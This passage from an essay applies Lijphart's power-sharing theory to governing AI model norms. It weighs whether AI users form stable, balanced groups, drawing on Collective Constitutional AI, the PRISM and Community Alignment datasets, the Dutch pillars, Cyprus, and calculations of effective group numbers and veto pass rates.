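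The fourth criterion has no direct equivalent, because users do not vote for parties that represent them to the developer. We can still ask whether the main division among users is likely to stay the same, which isn't guaranteed even in states. According to Lijphart, Belgium shared power mainly among religious and ideological groups up to about 1970 and mainly between language groups afterwards. Divisions over AI may shift faster, since each new model ability can raise questions that nobody was arguing about a year earlier.

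On Lijphart's threefold classification, then, AI users would be non-plural, although many of them live in plural societies.

### How much of the disagreement lies between groups?

Even without organisations, people might hold views that fall into distinct clusters, which leaders could later organise. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, was an early test of this. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a model and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that groups people who vote alike. Polis sorted the participants into two groups, but the groups agreed on most of the proposals.

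The project gave these two groups some protection from majority rule. For each proposal, Polis can multiply the share of one group that agrees by the share of the other. Suppose one group contains 80 per cent of the participants. If 90 per cent of that group and 20 per cent of the smaller one agree with a proposal, it has 76 per cent support overall but a combined score of only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A proposal that 70 per cent of each group agrees with has less support overall but ranks higher, because it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This works somewhat like a mutual veto, but without leaders or lasting segments. The groups exist only in the voting data, and members may not know they belong to one.

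Later researchers collected people's reactions to actual answers from AI models. For the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, participants talked to 21 models, often about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare PRISM with Community Alignment, a larger dataset they built at Meta. In both datasets, people choose the answer they prefer from a small set.

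| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons between answers | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People in balanced samples | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (US, France, Italy, Brazil and India) |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

The figures in the last row matter most for finding groups. To learn whether Hindus disagree with Muslims or mainly with other Hindus, researchers need several people's judgements of the same answers. In PRISM, only one person judged the answers to each prompt. With Community Alignment, researchers could measure how much disagreement is between groups and how much is within them, if they know which groups people belong to. The balanced samples match people on age, gender and ethnicity, which may not be the divisions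 that matter in a dispute over norms.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, drawn from a list of 60 that included travel recommendations and help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers selected three of the answers to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and a balanced one in between. The fourth was a model's default answer, which they left out of the main analysis.

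Most of the requests measured people's positions on two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced answer as 0.5, and a secular or self-expression answer as 1. Each person's score on a scale was the average of the answers they chose.

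In all five countries, people's scores varied widely but formed a single hump centred near 0.5. We would expect two humps if a country were split into two hostile camps. The single hump counts against treating each country's users as a few solid blocs, although it does not rule out groups.

Two camps with different average scores can together produce a single hump. For example, two camps of equal size might average 0.4 and 0.6 on the secular scale, with scores in each following a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.2. The variance within the camps is then 0.2², or 0.04. Each camp's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between the camps is 0.1², or 0.01, which is only a fifth of the total. If we picked one person at random from each camp, the person from the more traditional camp would be the more secular of the two about 24 per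 cent of the time.

Two such camps produce a single hump as long as their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. At that limit, half of the variance lies between the camps. The survey result is therefore compatible with groups that matter a fair amount, but not with two equal camps that account for nearly all the disagreement. The main results do not break down the variation by religion or party, so the share that lies between such groups is unknown.

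The scores are also rough. About 70 per cent of the requests tested the two scales, so if these were evenly divided, a typical person answered around seven on each. Someone who chose at random among the three prepared answers would have an expected score of 0.5, but with only seven choices that score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Some of the variety within countries may therefore be noise. Noise could also make two camps look like a single group. The survey also asked about everyday answers, not the rules in a behaviour document, so two people who like the same travel advice may still clash over what a model should say about abortion.

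Zhang and colleagues put the same requests to 21 leading models and found that the models' English answers were almost always on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. The rest preferred something more traditional, or more concerned with security, than the models offered. A complaint shared by so many people could turn a social difference into a conflict group. But these people would not all want the same change, since someone who cares most about economic security may not be religious.

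### Divisions that cut across one another

In each country surveyed, a substantial number of people were clearly in each of the four corners formed by the two scales. For example, some people gave both traditional answers and answers that favoured individual autonomy. If the two divisions reinforced each other, most people would be in two opposite corners. The choice of scales may partly explain this result, because Inglehart and Welzel were looking for separate dimensions of variation. Still, the result suggests that a council could infer fairly little about a user's other views from that user's view of religion.

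Political scientists read such cross-cutting divisions in two ways. In the older view, these divisions keep conflicts mild in any democracy, which makes majority rule tolerable and power-sharing less necessary. Barry's doubts about Switzerland rest on this view. The Swiss may get on well because their divisions cross, and if so, Switzerland offers little evidence of how power-sharing would work in a truly divided society.

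In the other view, cross-cutting divisions help power-sharing itself. Knappskog reports Lijphart's argument that language in Belgium cuts across religion and class, so Catholics or workers can cooperate across the language border on religious or social questions. Lijphart later dropped such divisions from his list of conditions.

Both views can be right, but about different amounts of crossing. Belgium's language communities remain distinct even though they have links with each other and their members disagree about wages. If the links multiplied until language no longer predicted how people voted, who their friends were or which associations they joined, there would be no language segments left to share power. Daalder adds that the literature is unclear about whether crossing affects leaders or ordinary people. Mixed loyalties might make it easier for leaders to compromise, but followers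 who have them might not regard any one leader as theirs.

AI users seem closer to the point where the segments disappear. On the imaginary council of delegates for secular, Christian, Muslim and Hindu users, many of the Muslim and Christian delegates might vote together on same-sex relationships. They might find allies among secular feminists on erotic writing. On whether a model should help write software that could break into a computer, a Muslim security engineer probably has more in common with an atheist security engineer than with a Muslim schoolteacher. Religious delegates would have no clear mandate from their users on that rule, or on most rules about medical advice, privacy or copyright.

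These crosscutting divisions would make deadlock less likely, since different disputes would usually divide people differently. But they also weaken the case for giving religious groups a veto over the whole document. A body whose coalitions could change with each question, as the blocking rule of Dong and colleagues allows, would suit these users better than a council of fixed groups.

Fixed groups also leave some people out. Bosnia's constitution reserves the three places in its presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb, so a Jewish or Roma citizen who identifies as none of these cannot stand. On a segment council, a Buddhist would face the same problem, and so would a Christian who does not want a Christian delegate to speak for her. The more ways users differ, the more of them would have no seat that suits them.

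### Why territory helps

Lijphart thought that groups get on better when they have less to do with each other. He wrote in 1971 that "good social fences may make good political neighbours". This idea underlies geographical concentration, the condition that articles on power-sharing most often link to success.

Besides reducing contact, living apart makes self-government easier. If most French-speakers live in one region, that region can run French-speaking schools without asking the Dutch-speakers, and national politicians have one less issue to argue about. Knappskog adds that federal regions tend to be more homogeneous than the whole country and provide new places to settle sensitive questions. He also distinguishes keeping segments apart, which is a method of power-sharing, from segments already living apart, which is a favourable condition.

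Critics dispute the benefit of isolation. Contact under good conditions can reduce prejudice, and many people in Northern Ireland tell pollsters they would rather live and work in mixed surroundings. According to Butenschøn, Barry had a different worry. He thought that religious groups and classes usually disagree about how to run the country they share, but ethnic groups may disagree about whether to share a country at all, which leaves little to bargain over. In that case, giving each ethnic group its own region may make partition more likely.

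The dispute over AI norms is mostly the kind Barry thought suitable for bargaining, because people are arguing about how a shared model should behave. AI users also have little of the contact that worried Lijphart, since they talk to the model one at a time and normally don't see each other's conversations. A Hindu and a Muslim might meet at school or in a queue for housing, but they don't meet by using the same model. They come into conflict over the rules they share, so separating them would help only if it left them with fewer shared rules.

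### How the Dutch pillars rose and dissolved

The Netherlands shows that groups can live separate lives without separate territory. Dutch writers called the country's segments pillars. There were Catholic, Protestant and socialist pillars, and a looser liberal one was sometimes counted as a fourth. Members of different pillars could live in the same street, but their separate schools, newspapers, unions, broadcasters and parties kept them apart. Butenschøn notes that in a completely segmented society, ordinary members of different segments have practically no dealings with each other, while their leaders meet to bargain.

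The pillars may have fully developed only after the settlement of 1917, which dealt with religious schools, the right to vote and proportional representation. Daalder thinks the groups built their strong networks of organisations only after the settlement, and that it helped the pillars grow.

If Daalder is right, the absence of segments today is a weaker objection to a segment council, because the council could create them. If Christian users had a seat, a budget and a say over the model's answers, they would have a reason to form associations. That might satisfy Lijphart's third criterion within a few years, but the developer would have deepened a division to manage it. Butenschøn reports the more general complaint that power-sharing freezes divisions that would otherwise keep changing, because some group can always veto a reform that would take away its place.

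Leaders also worked to keep the pillars apart. For most of the period, the Catholic hierarchy banned Catholic workers from cooperating with workers outside the pillar, especially secular socialists. Ronald Kieve, a Marxist critic whom Butenschøn discusses, took this as evidence that the system helped ruling groups divide the working class. Whether or not he was right, bishops could threaten disobedient Catholics with the loss of something that mattered to them, whereas a delegate for Christian AI users could do little to stop those users from opening another version of the model.

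The pillars began to break down in the 1960s anyway. Churchgoing fell, and television let people watch every pillar's programmes at home. The Catholic party's share of the vote dropped from about 32 per cent in 1963 to about 18 per cent in 1972, so Dutch election results no longer even roughly matched the sizes of the segments. The party merged with the two main Protestant parties in 1980, and the Catholic and socialist union federations also merged. In an article printed alongside Lijphart's in 2002, Ruud Koole and Hans Daalder write that the pillars have "virtually disappeared" and suggest that the decline of ideological segmentation cannot be reversed.

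The decline of the Dutch pillars is discouraging for any plan that depends on stable groups of AI users. Leaving a pillar could mean that a family had to change its school, union and newspaper and face the disapproval of relatives, yet huge numbers of people left within a generation. An AI user could leave a group by changing a setting, so the council's seat shares would soon be out of date, and a leader who made an unpopular concession might lose followers before the next meeting.

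Dutch democracy nevertheless survived the end of the pillars. Politics became more adversarial in the 1960s and 1970s, then returned to compromise in the 1980s. On Lijphart's index of consensus democracy, which includes broad coalitions and proportional elections, the Netherlands scored 1.34 in 1945–70 and 1.16 in 1971–96. In the later period, only Switzerland and Belgium scored higher among the six countries he compared. If leaders compromised before the pillars had fully formed, as Daalder argues, and continued to do so after the pillars dissolved, a habit of compromise does not depend on separate groups. A developer could try to encourage such habits without dividing its users into segments.

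Lijphart suggests that ethnic and linguistic divisions need power-sharing for longer than religious and ideological ones. Belgium and Switzerland remained largely consociational in the 1990s, while Austria, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had become much less so. Six countries are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible, since it is harder to give up a mother tongue than to stop going to church. If the main disputes over AI are religious and ideological, a segment council might be needed only temporarily. Language groups would last longer, but users who share a language may not agree on what the rules should be.

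### Could separate versions replace separate places?

A developer could give each group a version of the model that reflects its values. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort. With separate versions, each group could get the answer it prefers without having to persuade the other. This would be a form of segmental autonomy without territory, like giving Dutch Catholics and Protestants their own schools.

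Their experiments suggest that this is technically feasible, provided that developers collect people's preferences between answers that differ in the relevant way. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set contained a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time on average, and a survival answer 30 per cent of the time. Religious users who rate such sets may never see the answer they would have chosen. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, without naming any particular values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

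They next tried to steer two of Meta's Llama models towards each end of the two scales, using one method that put examples in the prompt and three that fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning on the usual kind of answers, even those that PRISM had collected from 21 models, changed the models little. Another AI model, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned versions to the originals about as often as chance would predict. When the models were fine-tuned on the more varied answers, the judge rated them closer to the intended values in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

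A win here means only that the tuned model gave, for instance, a more traditional answer than the original, not that traditional believers would accept the answer as their own. The same AI judge chose the training examples and scored the results. When the researchers checked it against 120 comparisons that people had labelled, its choices matched the labels 86 per cent of the time on the secular scale and 78 per cent on the other. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend releasing models tuned solely to one of these values, and a real version for a group would have to reflect much more than a position on two scales.

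To some extent, different groups already get different models, although nobody agreed to this. The 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values. A Hindi-speaking user and an English-speaking user may therefore get different moral advice from the same product. Deliberately making a version for each group would at least let the groups discuss and correct these differences.

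Separate versions of a model would work best where an answer mainly affects the person who asks for it, as with grief, religious observance or the tone of personal advice. Separate versions would not settle the rules that protect other people. If a model helps someone make a weapon or harass a neighbour, the harm can reach people outside the user's group, so other groups have an interest in that version too. A version for Muslims also could not settle how the secular version describes Islam. Regions in a federal state have a similar problem with pollution that crosses their borders, but for an AI model these shared matters would include many of the most serious rules.

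An adult can choose her own version, but a parent, school or employer may choose one for somebody else. A teenager with doubts about her religion might then have a family model that would discuss them only from that religion's point of view. The Dutch pillars had a similar effect on children in religious schools, although a child could still find another pillar's newspaper in a shop. A developer could reduce the problem by requiring every version to explain opposing views on request, but the council would have to negotiate each such requirement as another common rule.

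The same technology can also divide users much more finely. Community Alignment records a median of 26 conversations per person, partly so that researchers can study personalisation, in which a model adapts to one individual. If that works well, a model could offer a prayer to a grieving Catholic who wants one and respond suitably to another who doesn't, without needing a Catholic version. Group versions make most sense if people want to decide the model's character together, as members of a community. A church might well want that for a model it offers its members, but that desire comes from the church, not from using the same AI.

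AI users do not form the lasting, organised segments that the theory requires. They have no organisations of their own along segment lines, and they could leave any group that a developer created for them. Lijphart's condition of geographical concentration cannot be applied to them literally, but its purpose of letting groups govern themselves could be partly served. Separate versions of an AI system could let groups decide many personal matters for themselves, though the rules that protect outsiders would still have to be common to all.

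## Would the groups be few, balanced and equal?

No religion, language or country contains a majority of humanity, so a segment council for a worldwide AI model could probably avoid having a majority segment, the obstacle Lijphart considered most serious. The other conditions about size and wealth are harder to meet. Humanity falls into about four large groups by religion but dozens by language, so a developer could get almost any number of groups it wanted by choosing how to divide people. People in rich countries also use AI much more than people in poor ones, so groups with equal numbers of members would not have equal weight.

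### Why size matters to bargaining

A majority segment gives up more than any other segment when it agrees to share power, because it would win every vote under ordinary majority rule. For this reason, Lijphart (1996), in *The Puzzle of Indian Democracy*, calls a solid majority the most serious obstacle to power-sharing.

A majority can also keep order for a long time without sharing power. Ian Lustick called this "control", and Lijphart accepts that it explains some fairly stable systems, including Northern Ireland, where it kept the peace for four decades. He doubts that it is democratic or that it can last. But a majority that expects to stay in control has little reason to negotiate, which may partly explain why power-sharing is uncommon. Horowitz found that only about 20 of 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict had reached a power-sharing arrangement.

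The absence of a majority is not enough, because each of two equal segments can hope that a small shift in population or turnout will put it in charge. According to Knappskog, Lijphart therefore preferred a balance among several segments and thought three or four the best number. With three segments of similar size, none can expect to rule alone, and if one refuses every compromise, the other two may make a deal without it.

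Having more groups makes bargaining more complicated. Three groups have three pairs of leaders who must get on with each other, ten groups have 45 pairs, and thirty groups have 435. A concession that satisfies one group may also upset another that had already agreed.

These conditions can conflict. When Lijphart rated India in 1996, he scored it well for having no majority and for a rough balance between groups, because it has a great many minorities. He scored it badly for the number of groups, since it has fourteen major languages alone. Dividing people into more groups removes a majority but adds parties to the negotiation. Three to five segments is a compromise between these two problems.

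### How the majority in Cyprus came to resent shared power

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 with a population that was about 80 per cent Greek and 18 per cent Turkish. According to Schneckener, its constitution provided for a Greek president and a Turkish vice-president, both with extensive vetoes. There were seven Greek ministers and three Turkish ones. Parliament had 35 Greek members and 15 Turkish ones, and each group had veto rights. Greeks were to hold 70 per cent of civil service posts and 60 per cent of places in the army.

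The Turkish share was well above 18 per cent everywhere. Per head, Turkish Cypriots had nearly twice as many ministers as Greek Cypriots and were due almost three times as many places in the army. Belgium also over-represents its minority, but by less. French-speakers are about 40 per cent of the population and hold half the cabinet, so they have about one and a half times as many ministers per head as Dutch-speakers.

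The civil service caused the most disputes, according to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*. Turkish Cypriots complained that the government was not applying the 70:30 ratio. Greek Cypriots thought the ratio discriminated against them and argued that too few Turkish candidates were qualified to fill the quota.

The army never got started. President Makarios wanted soldiers from both communities to serve together at every level. Vice-President Küçük accepted mixed battalions but insisted on separate companies within them, and in October 1961 he vetoed the president's plan. Makarios then said that the country could not afford an army, and each community formed its own paramilitary force. Turkish members of parliament also vetoed income tax legislation, which left the government short of money.

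In November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments to the Cypriot constitution. They would have abolished the vetoes, merged the separate town governments and reduced the Turkish share of the civil service to match the Turkish share of the population. In *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State* (1963), Makarios complained of provisions "conflicting with internationally accepted democratic principles". Turkish Cypriots regarded these provisions as essential to their security. Turkey rejected all thirteen amendments, fighting began in December, and the Turkish Cypriots withdrew from the government.

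Any majority can make Makarios's argument. He did not have to ask for privileges for Greeks, because equal treatment of individuals would have given them control. The majority sees a minority veto as a denial of democracy, while the minority sees its removal as a takeover.

Lijphart holds the solid Greek majority mainly responsible for the collapse in Cyprus, but that cause is difficult to separate from others. Country Studies reports that Greek Cypriots objected to the independence settlement mainly because it barred union with Greece. Many also thought that outsiders had imposed it. People who want to join another country may resent a constitution that prevents this, even if its quotas are perfectly proportional. There was also a large economic gap between the communities, which Schneckener says widened after independence. The case illustrates how a majority comes to resent sharing power,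 but it doesn't show that a majority is enough to wreck an arrangement.

If one segment had 80 per cent of a model's users, its members would probably react as the Greek Cypriots did when delegates for 18 per cent of the population blocked a rule they wanted. They could not take control through an election, because there is none, but they could put pressure on the developer or switch to a competitor. A developer that risked losing 80 per cent of its users would have a strong motive to give way.

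### How to count groups of unequal size

Cyprus had two main communities and some much smaller ones, but it would be misleading to say that it was divided into three or four. Political scientists use the effective number of groups to take account of size. Suppose we pick two people at random from the population. The probability that they belong to the same group is the sum of the squared shares of all the groups. The effective number is one divided by that probability:

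N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Three equal groups have an effective number of 3, because two people chosen at random would belong to the same group a third of the time. If one group is much larger than the others, the effective number falls towards 1.

If we treat the remaining 2 per cent of Cyprus's population as one group, the sum is 0.80² + 0.18² + 0.02² = 0.673, so the effective number is about 1.5. Bosnia's population before its war was 44 per cent Muslim, 31 per cent Serb and 17 per cent Croat, which leaves 8 per cent for everyone else. The sum is 0.44² + 0.31² + 0.17² + 0.08² = 0.325, so the effective number is about 3.1. The imaginary segment council, with groups of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, has an effective number of 3.3.

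The effective number of groups can look close to ideal even when one group has a majority. If one group has 51 per cent of the population and 49 others have 1 per cent each, the effective number is 3.8, but the largest group could outvote all the others combined. We therefore have to check the size of the largest group separately.

A bad score can also mislead. Lijphart put India's population at about 83 per cent Hindu, 12 per cent Muslim and 2 per cent Sikh. If we count everyone else as one group, India's effective number by religion is 1.4, slightly lower than Cyprus's. But Lijphart rated India as having no majority, because language, caste and sect divide Hindus so thoroughly that they don't act as a single political group.

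That could change if someone persuaded them to act together. In 1996 Lijphart described the growing strength of the Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that accused the government of pandering to minorities, as a major potential danger to power-sharing. The party has led India's national government since 2014. Whether a country has a majority segment therefore depends partly on which division its politicians emphasise.

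Lijphart warned that the measure also ignores how deep a division is. It would treat the division between Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland like the one in the Netherlands, Switzerland or Germany, and the mild difference between Frisians and other Dutch people like the language division in Belgium. It can also miss splits within a group, such as the one between supporters and opponents of the Church in Belgium and Austria, where nearly everyone was nominally Catholic.

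The study that put Luxembourg almost level with India counted only 1.01 ethnic groups in Austria and 1.08 in the Netherlands, two of the countries on which Lijphart had built his theory. Their important divisions were religious and ideological, so a count of ethnic groups missed them. An AI developer would also have to choose which division to count, so a count is useful only after someone has found out what people disagree about and how strongly.

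### Humanity by religion, language and country

Bosnia's score of 3.1 is close to the number of segments that Lijphart preferred. Three simple ways of dividing humanity give very different results.

Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025), in *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, sort the world's population into seven categories. In 2020 Christians made up 28.8 per cent, Muslims 25.6 per cent, people with no religion 24.2 per cent, Hindus 14.9 per cent and Buddhists 4.1 per cent. Another 2.2 per cent belonged to other religions, and 0.2 per cent were Jewish. The squared shares add up to 0.231, so the effective number of groups is 4.3.

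Wikipedia's *List of languages by number of native speakers* gives 2026 figures from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. Mandarin has 988 million native speakers, Spanish 487 million, English 372 million, Hindi 347 million, Portuguese 252 million, Bengali 232 million and Russian 133 million. The world population is about 8.3 billion, so native Mandarin speakers are only 12 per cent of humanity.

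The seven languages account for about a third of all people. Even without listing the thousands of others, we know the effective number must lie between 29 and 43. It would be 29 if all the others were as large as Russian, and 43 if they were all so small that they added almost nothing to the sum of squares.

The division by country is less fragmented because of India and China. United Nations estimates for 2025 give them about 17.8 and 17.2 per cent of the world's population. The United States is third, with 4.2 per cent. The effective number of countries is about 14.

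The users of an AI product are not a cross-section of humanity. In September 2025 Anthropic published each country's share of the use of its Claude app. The United States had 21.6 per cent and India, in second place, had 7.2 per cent. Since every other country had less than India, the effective number of countries must have been between about 10 and 19. These are shares of use rather than of people, so someone who used Claude every day counted for more than someone who tried it once. Anthropic also does not offer Claude in China, so the figures leave out the world's second most populous country.

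| Who is divided, and how | Largest group | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humanity, religious or not | 75.8% | 1.6 |
| Humanity, seven religious categories | 28.8% | 4.3 |
| Humanity, by country | 17.8% | About 14 |
| Humanity, by first language | 12% | 29 to 43 |
| Use of Claude in 2025, by country | 21.6% | 10 to 19 |

Only the division into seven religious categories comes close to Lijphart's ideal. The divisions by country and language have no majority group, but they have far too many groups for comfortable bargaining. The first row uses the same religious figures as the second but puts all believers together, which gives them a majority nearly as lopsided as the one in Cyprus.

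### Whoever draws the lines chooses the balance

A developer setting up a council could therefore produce a dominant majority, four large segments or dozens of small ones from the same users by choosing which differences to count, without falsifying any figures.

If the developer used the religious categories but split Christians into two equal segments, perhaps Catholics and all others, the effective number would rise from 4.3 to 5.3, and Muslims would become the largest segment. Christians would also get two vetoes instead of one. Muslims could then ask for separate Sunni and Shia segments, and Hindus could point to the divisions Lijphart described. Each request would be reasonable, but granting them all would produce a council that could hardly agree on anything.

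People with no religion are particularly doubtful as a segment. The Globalist reports that 1.3 billion of them lived in China in 2020, about 90 per cent of its population and more than two-thirds of the worldwide total. There is no obvious reason why they should want the same rules for a model as a secular person in Sweden. If the developer did not serve China, people with no religion would fall from 24 per cent of the population to 9 per cent of those remaining. The effective number of segments would fall only from 4.3 to 3.9, so this measure of overall balance would change little even though one group had lost most of its share.

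Language raises similar problems. English is the first language of 372 million people, but 1,493 million speak it, according to Wikipedia's *List of languages by total number of speakers*. English-speakers would be a fairly small group if the developer counted people by their first language, but they might be the largest by far if it counted the language in which people write to the model. Many Indians, Nigerians and Dutch people would probably write in English in at least some of their conversations. The developer would also have to decide whether all varieties of Arabic count as one language. Ethnologue lists no native speakers for Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in writing and formal speech, because people grow up speaking regional varieties.

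Governments can also alter the balance between groups in a state by moving a boundary. Schneckener recounts how Italy put the mainly German-speaking province of South Tyrol into a larger region in 1948, so that Italian-speakers became the majority. The later settlement kept the region but gave the province much more autonomy. German-speakers are about two-thirds of the province's population but a minority in the region. Schneckener thinks this gave both groups a reason to support protecting minorities.

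Something similar could happen across AI products. If secular users were the largest group on an American model and a small minority on a model built in the Gulf, they might accept limits on their power on the first in return for protection on the second. But the two developers, or the groups themselves, would have to link the bargains, whereas in South Tyrol one settlement covered both levels of government.

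The shares would also go out of date. Hackett and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2020 the Christian share of the world's population fell by 1.8 percentage points and the Muslim share rose by 1.8. The gap between them shrank from 6.8 points to 3.2. AI companies can gain or lose tens of millions of users in a year, so seats fixed when a council launched could soon look arbitrary. As in Lebanon, a group that benefited from the old shares could try to keep them.

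A developer could reduce the suspicion that it had chosen convenient groups by letting someone else define them, or by publishing its criteria before collecting the figures. It could also look for the division that best predicts disagreement about the model's rules, which would at least tie the groups to the dispute they are supposed to settle. But it might find that no division predicts much, in which case a balanced set of groups would have little to do with what users want.

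### What each extra veto costs

Suppose each group on a council blocks a proposal with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A proposal passes only if no group blocks it, so with n groups it passes with probability 0.9ⁿ. Three groups would pass 73 per cent of proposals, ten would pass 35 per cent, and thirty would pass only 4 per cent. For thirty groups to pass as many proposals as three, each would have to block only about one in a hundred.

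The share of proposals that pass depends on how many groups have a veto, however small those groups are. Humanity has 4.3 effective groups by religion, but the count has seven categories. If all seven had a veto, 48 per cent of proposals would pass. If only the four largest had one, 66 per cent would pass, but more than 500 million Buddhists, Jews and members of other religions would have no veto. Those small groups may most need protection, since they have the least influence in an ordinary vote.

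It is unrealistic to assume that groups' vetoes are independent, because groups often object to the same things. A proposal that the model should mock religious beliefs on request might draw vetoes from Christian, Muslim and Hindu delegates, while a rule about correcting arithmetic errors would draw none. When objections coincide, the same number of vetoes blocks fewer proposals, so more pass.

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose half of all proposals are contentious and half are routine. Each group blocks a contentious proposal with probability 0.18 and a routine one with probability 0.02, so its average probability of blocking is still 0.1.

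| Share of proposals that pass | 3 groups | 10 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Objections are independent | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| Half the proposals are contentious | 75% | 48% | 27% |
| All groups object to the same proposals | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Objections overlap as little as possible | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The assumption matters a great deal with thirty groups, but hardly at all with three unless objections coincide almost completely. In the second row, more than a quarter of all proposals pass, but nearly all of these are routine. People wanted a council for the contentious proposals, and fewer than one in 300 of those would pass.

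The error can also be in the opposite direction. Some disputes are direct conflicts, in which any text that satisfies one group offends another. For example, religious delegates object when a rule on abortion moves towards the secular position, and secular delegates object when it moves back. The bottom row of the table shows the extreme case, in which each veto falls on a different proposal. Groups may also block proposals they don't much mind to win concessions on other issues, and there are more chances to do this when there are more groups.

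The independent calculation probably overstates the chance of a formal veto on proposals that reach a vote, because delegates would talk beforehand, drop hopeless ideas and change the wording to meet objections. But a low count of vetoes would not prove that the council was working well. Küçük used the vice-president's veto only once, yet Cyprus ended up with no common army. A veto also deters people from making proposals they expect to lose.

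India has kept far more than five groups together partly by using vetoes narrowly. As Lijphart explains, the central government agreed in 1965 not to make Hindi the only official language without the consent of the main non-Hindi-speaking regions. Those regions did not get a veto over everything else. Twenty years later, Muslim leaders objected to a Supreme Court ruling on payments to a divorced Muslim woman, and parliament passed a law that reversed it. This veto also concerned a matter that leaders could present as their own community's.

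If each proposal touched the vital interests of only three groups out of thirty, and only those three could block it, the pass rate would return to 73 per cent. A council could therefore include many groups if it defined vital interests narrowly. Limiting the veto in this way would be easier for guidance on one religion's dietary law than for a rule about the model's answers to all users, because delegates could plausibly argue that almost any general rule on sex, death, family or religion affected every group.

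### Equal numbers, unequal money

The fourth condition is rough socio-economic equality between the groups, though this does not always have to exist before they agree to share power. Schneckener notes that Italian-speakers in South Tyrol were still better off than German-speakers when the main settlement was made around 1970, and that German-speakers caught up over the following decade. Flanders was catching up with French-speaking Wallonia while Belgium built its power-sharing institutions, whereas in Cyprus the gap between the groups widened.

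Different kinds of inequality can also offset each other. According to Knappskog, Lijphart observed that French-speaking Belgians feared the Flemings' greater numbers, while the Flemings feared French economic and cultural dominance. In Malaysia, the Chinese had more economic power and the Malays more political power. Each side had something the other needed, so both had a reason to bargain.

AI use follows national income closely. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, had used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Use was growing in both, but the gap had widened slightly, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of the year to 10.6 in the second.

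Anthropic's figures from September 2025 show a steeper difference for one product, Claude. Countries with 1 per cent more income per person used Claude about 0.7 per cent more per person. On that pattern, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the level expected from its working-age population, while India's was about a quarter of its expected level and Nigeria's a fifth.

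This makes it very important whether seats are allocated by population or by use. In a council of 100 seats allocated by population, India would have about 18 seats and the United States about 4. If the seats were allocated by each country's use of Claude in 2025, India would have about 7 and the United States about 22. Supporters of counting use could say that those who use a model have the greatest stake in its rules. But people who can't afford to use it much may still live with decisions that others make with its help, and they might become users later. Counting use would give them the fewest seats while the council was settling its basic rules.

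Payment would shift the balance further. Two groups might each have 100 million users, with 10 per cent of the richer group paying 20 dollars a month and 1 per cent of the poorer group paying 5 dollars. The richer group would then bring in 200 million dollars a month and the poorer group 5 million. If one in twenty of the richer group's payers left in protest, the developer would lose 10 million dollars a month, twice what the whole poorer group pays.

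Even if the two groups had the same number of seats and the same veto, the developer would have much more to fear from one of them. The developer would probably answer that group's complaints faster, draft proposals with its reaction in mind and give it more chances to try new versions. Businesses would add to this imbalance, because a company that buys access for thousands of employees can negotiate directly with the developer, and its wishes may not match those of any segment.

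In Malaysia, the poorer group's numbers mattered because its members had votes. A model's users have only the votes that a council's charter gives them, so greater numbers would offset having less money only if the developer agreed. The poorer group does have some bargaining power, since companies want users who may pay later and don't want to lose them to a competitor. But that power depends on expected growth, which a developer that needed money quickly might discount heavily.

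Quality also varies by language. MMLU-ProX, a 2025 test that puts the same exam questions to models in 29 languages, found that models did well in widely used languages and markedly worse in those with less training text, with gaps of up to 24.3 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these gaps may have narrowed. Where they remain, a group's members get poorer answers to ordinary questions. A rule that their delegates bargained for may also work less reliably in their language, which would make an equal right to change the document worth less to them.

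Inequality between groups, like their size, depends on how people are divided. Dividing them by country or language separates rich from poor quite sharply. Dividing them by religion does so less, because Christians include both Americans and Congolese, and Muslims include both Emiratis and Bangladeshis. Lijphart made a similar argument about India, where he thought economic differences within religious and language groups overshadowed the differences between them. He therefore gave India a good mark for equality, even though literacy in its cities was about two-thirds among Hindus and only half among Muslims.

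That reasoning is weaker for AI. An average across a religion can look fairly equal because it combines wealthy users with people who hardly use AI. The wealthy members would probably also find it easier to attend meetings, follow technical drafts and become delegates. A council could then balance rich Christians, Muslims and Hindus while the poorer members of all three religions had little say. Hindus would still be at a disadvantage as a group, because most live in India, where use of AI products like Claude is well below what its population would suggest.

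### Rating the four conditions

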